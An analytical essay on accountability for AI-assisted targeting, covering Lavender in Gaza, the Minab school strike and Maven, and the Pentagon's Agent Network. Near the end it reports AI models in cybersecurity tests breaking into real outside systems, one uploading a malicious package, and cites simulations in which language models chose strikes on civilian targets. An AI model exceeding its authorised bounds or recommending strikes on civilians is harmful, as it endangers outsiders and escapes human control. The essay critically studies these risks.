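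The casualty limit allowed for far more deaths than the error rate did. Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes on listed men in their homes. With an error rate of 10 per cent, ten of the strikes are aimed at someone who is not a militant. If the limit is 20 bystanders per strike, the rule permits up to 2,000 bystander deaths across the same 100 strikes. Few strikes would reach the limit, but one officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians, and 100 strikes like that would kill 1,000 bystanders. A flawless Lavender would have spared the ten men and their families, but not the bystanders in the other 90 homes.

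The limit was also applied to an estimate of how many people were in the house. +972 Magazine explains that software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house of ten counted as five. People crowd together when they shelter from bombing, so the estimate could be badly wrong. Kingsley describes a strike in November 2023 on a house in a largely deserted part of Gaza City. The military said it was aimed at a tunnel. The formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of people, but 52 were in the building, and by the survivors' count at least 42 of them died.

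B. defended the statistical approach. He said he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in the unit had lost someone. This is a version of Simpson and Müller's argument that a weapon is acceptable if it lowers the risk to civilians. But their example of a permissible weapon attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, while Lavender's reported error rate implies about eleven per hundred, not counting the targets' families. B.'s comparison also assumes that grieving soldiers would otherwise have drawn up the same list, but in earlier wars the army had not bombed junior militants in their homes.

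*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis that finds that Lavender breaches international humanitarian law. Individual criminal guilt would depend largely on whether it is reckless to approve a list knowing that one in ten of the men on it is not a militant, but not which ones, and on whether recklessness is enough to convict. Anyone who approved the list would find it difficult to argue that the deaths were unforeseeable.

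### Who decided what

Going by the officers' accounts, the decisions were divided as follows.

| Decision | Who made it | What was left to the approving officer |
|---|---|---|
| To attack every member of the military wing, even at home | Military leadership | Nothing |
| Which people to use as training examples | The data science team | Nothing |
| Which rating was high enough | Intelligence staff, under pressure from above | Little or nothing |
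| To accept a 10 per cent error rate without further checks | The army, after the sample | A check that the target was male |
| How many civilians a strike could kill | Military leadership | To apply the limit to the software's estimate |

The pressure for more targets came from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a highly critical essay in +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. When told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

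Ben Daniel argues that a human signature on each strike shows very little about the scale of the killing. The history of one order supports this. Kingsley reports that on 8 October the high command set a daily limit of 500 on the number of civilians all strikes together could endanger, enough for 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each. It removed that limit two days later. After that, officers could follow the rules on every strike with no fixed limit on the total number of civilians endangered.

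Junior officers had some discretion. One told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision. The units that insisted on overhearing a target talk about his military role show that at least some could check more strictly in the same war with the same technology.

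In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) argues that such systems divide responsibility among designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders until none of them is fully responsible for the act. The casualty limit is an exception, since it was a written order issued at a known hour by people whom an inquiry could identify. The threshold is harder to trace because it changed from day to day and the officers did not say who had the authority to lower it.

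Hardly anyone has been held accountable for these decisions so far. By the end of 2024, according to Kingsley, the military was known to have dismissed two officers for their part in the air campaign, over a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and no one had faced charges. A military panel was examining hundreds of strikes, but it may find little evidence. Abraham's sources said that the army stopped checking who had died in attacks on junior militants, including whether the target had been killed. The army therefore could not tell whether the 90 per cent figure was still accurate.

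### The moral crumple zone

Küsters and Conradie (2026) observe in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that Israel formally keeps a human in the loop but has arranged the work so that real control is improbable. The officer therefore approves, under their own name, a decision that other people had largely made already.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

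One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, but the reactor was losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had skimped on valve tests, but the press blamed human error. In another case, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring a computer. They reacted wrongly, and 228 people died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

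Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered none. Investigators had months to trace the fault to the software before the press reported the story, and the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. Elish expects crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident, and in systems that worked as designed, where the operator looks like the only faulty part.

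Lavender meets the second condition, since the army had accepted that one name in ten could be wrong. The IDF's published account would also make it easy to blame the analyst. If its rules forbid relying on Lavender alone, an analyst who did so broke them, but the people who approved the list and demanded more targets did not. No case of an analyst being blamed this way has become public, and the approving officers are anonymous and, as far as is known, unpunished, so the crumple zone in Gaza is so far only a risk.

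The comparison with the pilots also has limits. The crew of Flight 447 had about four minutes to understand an emergency and were trying to save everyone on board. Officers who used Lavender repeated the same task dozens of times a day, and B. knew about the error rate. The officers' limited control reduces their share of the blame but does not remove it.

### An experiment on feeling responsible

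B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how a lack of real choice affects people's sense of responsibility. The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Something went wrong in every flight, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. One group could choose any of six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI had greyed out the supposedly unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. A correct action was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

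People with a single option felt less responsible than those in any other group, and also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, so people with a single option did not shift responsibility to the developer. The single-option group made the best decisions, as expected, since their only option was the right one. Participants in all groups could refuse every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this is because refusing could not solve the problem, which made it only a pseudo-choice.

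The single-option group was in a similar position to an officer who can approve a name or pass over it. The finding that two real options were enough suggests that officers would feel more responsible if they had one workable alternative, such as sending a name back for proper research. But the study measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. The participants were not experts, nobody could be hurt, and they took no orders from superiors. They also saw the drone crash, whereas officers who approved strikes on junior militants often never learned who had died. The simulated AI was always right until the last flight, but an officer who approved every man on Lavender's list would have been wrong about one time in ten, according to the army's own figures.

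## The Minab school strike: staff, data and time for checking targets

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Children were in class, and more than 150 people died. The school stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of that base. US target records apparently still listed the building as military. In Gaza, by the officers' account, the Israeli army measured an error rate and accepted it. Nobody is known to have accepted an error at Minab, so the question is whether anyone had the staff, data and time to notice one.

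### The toll and the target

Early counts of the dead were higher than later ones. In March, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Iranian state media have said 168, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded in an assessment it updated in October. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers.

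The school was easy to find. A wall separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. Air Force Times cites that analysis and a Reuters investigation that found the school's website and active social media accounts. Gizmodo quotes a Washington Post researcher who noticed that the school's colourful murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. However, an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) places the school inside the same walled compound as the base, behind its own fence. Someone who glanced at an overhead image with an old label could have mistaken the whole compound for a single military site.

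According to New York Times reporting summarised by Gizmodo, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, labelled the school as a target and passed the information to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Investigators did not yet fully understand how the bad information had travelled.

### What investigators have found

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the public knows of them only through leaks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. President Trump had suggested that Iran might be to blame.

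According to The Decoder's summary of a later, more specific Los Angeles Times account, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note about them. The people who prepared the strike missed the note, which investigators blamed partly on computer systems that did not exchange information. If this account is right, the military had the information that would have saved the school but failed to get it to the people preparing the strike.

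Officials have conceded little in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but Airwars notes that as of June the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians. The Pentagon put off a related review of its intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In July members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

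The UN mission published its own findings on 17 September. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had strayed, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the investigators considered US forces reckless.

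Someone can aim at a building without knowing that it is full of children, and the crime the mission named does not require a wish to kill civilians. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, so it judged recklessness without the Pentagon's account of who checked the target and how.

### What Maven is known to have done

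The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main software for planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to have AI spot objects in drone footage. It now combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on one screen. Like Lavender, it is a decision-support system.

Maven's part in the campaign as a whole is well documented. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) credits them with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets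 and to help choose the weapons.

The evidence about language models is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources. Several people familiar with US operations told CNN's Lyngaas that tools such as Anthropic's Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day.

None of this establishes that Maven or Claude proposed the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified it as a target. Central Command declined to discuss AI's role during the inquiry. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on unnamed sources who blame people. Semafor explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed site the military had identified long before.

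That explanation fits the reports about the Defense Intelligence Agency's label, but it only addresses whether AI picked the school. Even if the sources are right that people made the original mistake, Maven could have contributed by moving an old label from the database to a strike plan so quickly that nobody looked at it again. Only the strike's records could show whether this happened.

### Who set the staff, the data and the pace

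Several groups shared control over whether anyone would catch the error in the label, regardless of who is responsible for the label itself. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the target data, and Central Command used it. It is not publicly known how many people checked the Minab entry, when they last checked it or how long they took.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose job is to prevent civilian deaths, had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year, The Intercept (2026) reports, and officials said in July that it still had nine. Wes Bryant, a senior adviser in the programme, lost his job in the cuts. ProPublica describes how the programme declined as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority. The Daily Beast, citing Politico, reports cuts of up to 90 per cent in the offices that oversee the Pentagon's conduct.

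The pace of strikes rose as these offices shrank. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That is an average of over 400 a day. No order setting a daily number of targets has become public, but Hegseth made his preference clear shortly after the war began, when he criticised "stupid rules of engagement" at a press conference (Michigan Public, 2026). Stanley presents it as an achievement that Maven lets operations grow without more staff. In Iraq and Afghanistan, he writes, "scaling operations meant scaling people".

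There is a good reason to want such software. During those wars, drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone watching the footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. No realistic number of extra staff could review that much material, but checking a list of 1,000 buildings is a far smaller job.

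### An illustrative example: minutes per target

The time available for each check follows from three numbers:

minutes per target = checkers × hours worked × 60 ÷ number of targets

The hypothetical example below uses the civilian-protection center's two staffing levels and the rounded number of targets on the first day. It assumes that all staff spend eight hours a day checking targets and have no other work. The center actually had other duties, and it is not clear that it would have reviewed this target.

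| | 40 checkers | 9 checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per target if they must check 1,000 in one day | 19 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Working days needed to spend an hour on each of the 1,000 | just over 3 | 14 |

If the rules require two people to check each target separately, the times in the first row fall by half, to about ten minutes and two minutes. Spending an hour on each target within a single day would take 125 checkers. Unless software that prepares a strike in seconds also does some of the checking, it does not improve any of these figures and only gives the same people more targets to check.

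The second row matters more for Minab. The school was a fixed building that had been there for a decade and in the records for years, so people could have checked it before the war. An hour is enough to look at a recent satellite image and search the web for what is at the address, so even nine people could have checked 1,000 fixed sites in less than three weeks. The rush of the first day is therefore a poor excuse for the mistake, though it might excuse one about a missile launcher that appeared that morning.

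### Whether understaffing makes someone responsible

People who decide both how many targets to strike and how many staff will check them also decide how careful the checks can be. By Himmelreich's test, they control the risk of a wrongful strike, even if they have never heard of Minab. Anyone who runs a target list with entries more than ten years old can expect some of the buildings to have changed use, even if they could hardly have foreseen that this one would be a school.

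It is harder to show that more staff would have prevented the strike. If the Los Angeles Times account is right, one analyst had already done the necessary work. Forty people reading the same outdated entry would have approved it just as nine would, so extra staff would have helped only if they had looked at recent images or could search the system that held the note. The lack of a connection between the systems may therefore have mattered more than the cuts, and nobody has said publicly whether anyone chose to leave them unconnected, or who did. The cuts are more clearly linked to what happened after the strike. Officials told The Intercept that the center's remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab.

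Understaffing also complicates the legal duty to take precautions, because that duty requires only what is feasible. An officer with four minutes per target can check less than one with an hour, so the duty becomes easier to meet as conditions get worse. If only that officer were judged, a government could reduce its obligations by dismissing the people who carry them out. A fair judgement has to include those who set the conditions. The officer still bears some responsibility, since someone who knows that four minutes is too short can object or refuse to approve, at least for targets that pose no immediate threat.

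### The September hearing and the defenders of the system

On 16 September 2026, the day before the UN mission published its conclusions, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) brought five witnesses before members of Congress. The commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, can hold hearings but cannot pass laws. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the main warning was that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has prepared.

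One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of Carnegie, later told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. In his view, leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

Defenders of the system say that people remain in charge. In a video statement quoted by Newswav, Cooper said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI helps leaders make smarter decisions. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident there was a human in the loop. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped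 with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. All three may be correct, but a person's involvement is little evidence of how carefully that person could check the target. Officers in Gaza also approved every strike, some after 20 seconds.

Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, reports that Hegseth told senators AI gives the military an advantage in areas that include "targeting cycles". Stanley's argument, that AI can search large amounts of data faster than any analyst and often more accurately, bears more directly on civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, disputes that this has made strikes safer and finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. The rise in deaths may have another cause, such as an increase in the number of strikes. But those who say that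 Maven protects civilians need to show that it does, and the Pentagon has the data needed to check.

The Minab strike offers some support for Stanley's view of what the technology could do. Software that can search thousands of sources could have compared the old label with newer images, the school's website and the analyst's note, and sent the entry back to a person. It would have needed access to those sources and an instruction to look for reasons not to strike. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Semafor that finding the right balance between humans and machines would be crucial to future training. Dividing computing time between finding targets and ruling them out is also a decision about resources.

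### Who has answered for the strike

No one is publicly known to have been charged, dismissed or disciplined over the school strike. The Pentagon's investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the public does not know whether they have questioned the officials who cut the civilian-protection staff or maintained the databases. The International Criminal Court is an unlikely venue, since neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Trump said in March that he was "willing to live with" whatever the report showed. He can release the report or order the Pentagon to release it. Until then, neither Congress nor the victims' families can tell whether the inquiry looked beyond the people who approved the target.

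## The Pentagon's Agent Network: how an agent's design moves decisions

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to give US commanders AI agents that scan incoming intelligence and propose what to do about it. Agents that could search all the military's systems might have found the analyst's note that the planners of the Minab strike reportedly missed. But they would also largely determine which facts reach a commander, and their designers choose how they do this long before anyone plans a strike.

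### What the Pentagon announced

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. It adds that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Cameron Stanley's office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The two main contractors are Palantir, which makes Maven, and the start-up Lumbra. Perez, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, writes that the first uses will be in decision-making and "predictive targeting".

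Commanders will probably use the agents inside software they already have. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes the aim as embedding agents in command systems such as Maven. CSIS reports that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and that the software can rank the aircraft and weapons available for a strike. In exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those 20 people still decide what to look at next, a task an agent can take over.

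The project carries out a strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In it, Pete Hegseth called for agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not do quite what people want. He asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. Each project has a single accountable leader. The memo requires measures of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", but not a count of wrong recommendations.

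Hegseth wanted a first demonstration by users within six months, and the announcement came two weeks before that deadline. No public report since then describes a command using Agent Network in an operation, but the systems around it have grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. Stanley told Congress in May that the Pentagon's general AI portal had already deployed over 60,000 agents for tasks such as searching federal law.

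If the agents search 400 sites overnight and present five, the commander chooses among those five. The commander can reject all of them, but cannot easily ask about a site that never appeared on the screen. The promise that the agents do not select targets is therefore true only if selecting means making the final choice.

### How an agent built on a language model works

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. By itself, it can only produce text. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describes an agent as a model wrapped in scaffolding, meaning tools, memory and planning loops. The tools are other programs the model can call, such as a database search or a drone's camera controls. The memory holds notes from earlier steps and missions.

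Suppose an officer types: "Find the launcher that hit the port last night and give me options." The agent might then proceed as follows.

1. The scaffolding puts together a text containing the officer's order, the designers' standing instructions, a list of tools and any relevant notes from memory.
2. The model writes a plan, for example to search radar tracks first and satellite images second, and a request to use the first tool.
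3. Ordinary software checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues from the longer text. If two radar tracks end near a quarry, it may request a drone image of the quarry, a step that nobody listed beforehand.
5. These steps repeat until the model judges that it has reached the goal, a limit on time or steps runs out, or the agent comes to an authorisation gate.
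6. The model writes up the options for the officer.

There is usually an element of chance in what the model writes, so the same order can lead to different searches on different days.

Designers have two ways to make an agent stop and ask. They can write an instruction, such as "consult an officer if you are unsure what a building is for", but the model has to interpret "unsure". Or they can build an authorisation gate into the scaffolding. The model cannot reinterpret a gate, so a gate is much safer for firing a weapon, but it covers only the actions its designers thought of and is not triggered when an agent never looks up what is at an address.

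### What reaches the commander's screen

An agent can consult only the systems that its designers have connected. It then has to decide which reports describe the same object. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour while a camera measures 38. An agent may conclude that both sensors saw one vehicle from different angles and with different delays. Older software needed a hand-written rule for each pair of sensors. When the agent combines the two reports, the commander sees one truck instead of two. If the agent is wrong, the commander doesn't see the second truck, which may be civilian.

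Designers also choose how confident the agent must be before it passes something on without a check. In a hypothetical case, an agent assesses 1,000 sites and sends those below 90 per cent confidence to an analyst. If there are 300 of them and each takes 20 minutes, checking them takes 100 hours, or about a day's work for 13 analysts. With a threshold of 70 per cent, perhaps only 45 sites fall below it, and two analysts can check them in a day. The other 255 of the 300 go to the commander unchecked. Israeli officers knowingly made a similar choice when they moved Lavender's threshold. But an agent's threshold may be set in a file that no officer has read, or the model may adjust it as it runs.

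Good design can also help the commander check an agent's work. Lumbra says its platform traces every claim an agent makes back to the original data (Wheatley, 2026, *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*). Another part of the platform tests agents before deployment, keeps evaluating them afterwards and enforces rules on what they may do. These are the company's own descriptions, but if tracing works as described, an officer could see that the words "military building" rested on a record more than ten years old and would have a reason to ask for a newer one. Tracing helps less with omissions, because a claim can have a good source while the note that contradicts it stays unopened.

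### Davidovic's argument about human judgement

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, thinks that for some agents no such improvement is enough. Her main example is data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. Anduril's command system, Lattice, already does this. There is no public evidence that Lattice relies on a language-model agent, and Davidovic asks what would change if it did.

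In her example, a commander says in the middle of an operation that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. In older systems, programmers had to define such a goal in advance. An agent could work from the sentence alone. It might notice that three cameras had picked up a little blue, like the hostage's clothing, and name the likeliest truck. Davidovic identifies four features that make this possible, and argues that each of them takes a decision away from people:

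- **Initiative.** The agent sends another drone or tries another kind of analysis without asking. It also decides when to ask.
- **Interpretation.** A drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request suggests some other number. The agent works out what the mismatch means.
- **Self-set sub-goals.** An agent with orders to keep control of the air over a sector breaks that order into smaller tasks and reorders them as events change. What it pursues is its own version of the commander's intent.
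- **Memory.** If shade from trees once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, the agent may accept a less certain match next time. Someone who does not know this cannot tell whether the agent knew more than they did or made a mistake.

Most governments and scholars agree that people must exercise judgement somewhere in the use of force, but they disagree on where and how. Davidovic thinks all of their positions require, at a minimum, that human judgement be part of the ordinary explanation of why things turned out as they did. Why a missile hit one truck and not another is explained mainly by the purpose of the mission and the data that singled out the truck. When an agent interprets the purpose and assembles the data, the commander's approval explains very little. Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion or battle management in lethal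 operations, now or in the foreseeable future, but she accepts that other uses may be compatible with human control.

### Three objections and her answers

Some would say that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic agrees that nobody has to decide at every step, but she thinks judgement made that early can be too remote from an outcome to explain it. Once the agent has set its own sub-goals and revised them using its own memories, neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions explain the result. This answer is convincing for an agent that has been accumulating memories for months, but much weaker for one that starts each mission with an empty memory and a fixed list of permitted sub-goals. Designers can build the second kind if they accept some loss of performance.

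Others would rely on people to supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this more seriously, because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgement. But she argues that the agent would take so many steps so quickly that only another AI system could follow them, and that system would also have to interpret what it detected. The person supervising it would be judging whether the software was performing normally, not whether there was a hostage on the truck. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

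The Pentagon's defence is that a commander makes the final decision. Davidovic replies with the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a man resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but what the officer left out explains her mistake.

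The comparison closely fits Minab, where the missing evidence was an analyst's note, although according to the public account no language model hid it. Commanders have always depended on subordinates who filter what they see, so filtering alone cannot make agents unacceptable. Analysts differ from agents in that a commander can question them and an inquiry can discipline them. The prosecutor example also overlooks that the prosecutor is partly at fault if she never asked about an alibi.

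Even if Davidovic is right about explanation, someone may still be responsible. Himmelreich holds that commanders answer for the risks they choose to take, and relying on an agent whose selection of evidence nobody can check is such a risk. Davidovic's argument is stronger against the idea that a signature at the end makes the process safe. She calls sign-off in such cases "window-dressing" and fears that it distracts governments from other protections. Since she considers a ban unrealistic, she asks for new testing methods, safeguards that do not depend on a language model's interpretation, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

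### Language models in simulated wars

Testing can show how an agent tends to behave. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, for example, Drinkall (2025) simulated an air war involving six fictional countries, all played by the same language model. On each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30, and the next turn began with a summary of events. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten in each of three settings: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

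Half of the menu was strikes. Five were on military targets, five were on dual-use targets such as railway stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five were on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall gave each strike on a dual-use or civilian target an assumed number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks. These numbers ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

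| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Assumed deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, early to late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 to 37.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 to 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 to 23.3 |

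Each simulation contained up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of its actions. But a strike on a hospital or a refugee camp is so plainly unlawful that any rate above zero is alarming. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. On these figures, replacing Gemini-2.5 with LLaMA-3.1 would nearly quadruple the number of civilian strikes, even if the orders stayed the same.

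This bears on Hegseth's 30-day rule. Thirty simulations per model were enough to show a difference in the number of civilian strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, but not between GPT-4o and either of them. A laboratory could run many more simulations in a few days. Someone would still have to require the tests and have the authority to delay a new model that did badly.

The experiment cannot predict what Agent Network would do. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and far stronger ones have replaced them. They had no special military training, although OpenAI's model was cleared for classified use at the time and Scale AI had adapted an earlier Meta model for military planning. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which about half the options were strikes may have encouraged violence, and the experiment had no human comparison group. The rise in deaths per strike may simply reflect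 wars that were getting worse.

The models also acted as governments, with nobody to overrule them. In a system that advises people, an officer would presumably reject a proposal to bomb a refugee camp. Dual-use strikes are the greater worry in such a system, because they were far more common and can be lawful. Whether to hit a railway station depends on who is using it that day, and the officer would rely on the agent for that information.

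### When a cybersecurity test reached real computers

Some decisions about how to set up agents have already led them to break into outsiders' systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's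 AI* (2026).

Anthropic blamed both the configuration and its models' behavior. It found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. People contributed to both causes, since those who set up the tests relied on instructions to set a boundary that the network did not enforce, and those who trained the models produced systems that kept going when the evidence contradicted those instructions. A closed network or a more cautious model might have prevented the break-ins.

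The testers could have foreseen this, whatever theory of machine agency one holds. Anyone who gives a model the tools to attack computers has an obvious reason to check beforehand which computers it can reach. A commander who launches a weapon into an area supposedly free of civilians likewise has a duty to check first, and is not excused because the weapon's instructions described the area as empty.

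The US Army wants to use similar abilities deliberately. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) reports on documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme in which Army Cyber Command plans agents that find their own way through an adversary's networks and "neutralize" targets there, which can mean temporarily disabling or deleting them. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called the plan "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already attacked computers that were not their intended targets. Military networks often connect to civilian ones, so the boundary around the target would matter at least as much as it did in the tests, and these agents would have orders to do damage.

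### What designers answer for, and what commanders do

Nichols, who learned to lead people in the military and runs dozens of agents as a hobby, argues that commanders must own every authority and every risk because an agent, unlike a soldier, does not become answerable for carrying out the orders it receives. He is right that a commander cannot pass responsibility to an agent, but that does not mean the commander should carry all of it, since much of the risk comes from choices other people made earlier.

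Designers should answer for the choices that only they can see: which sources the agent searches, how it merges and ranks reports, what it leaves out, and whether its stopping points are enforced by code or only requested in words. They should also tell commanders honestly where the agent fails, because commanders cannot infer from its success at hard tasks that it will succeed at simple ones. Nichols reports that one Anthropic model completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

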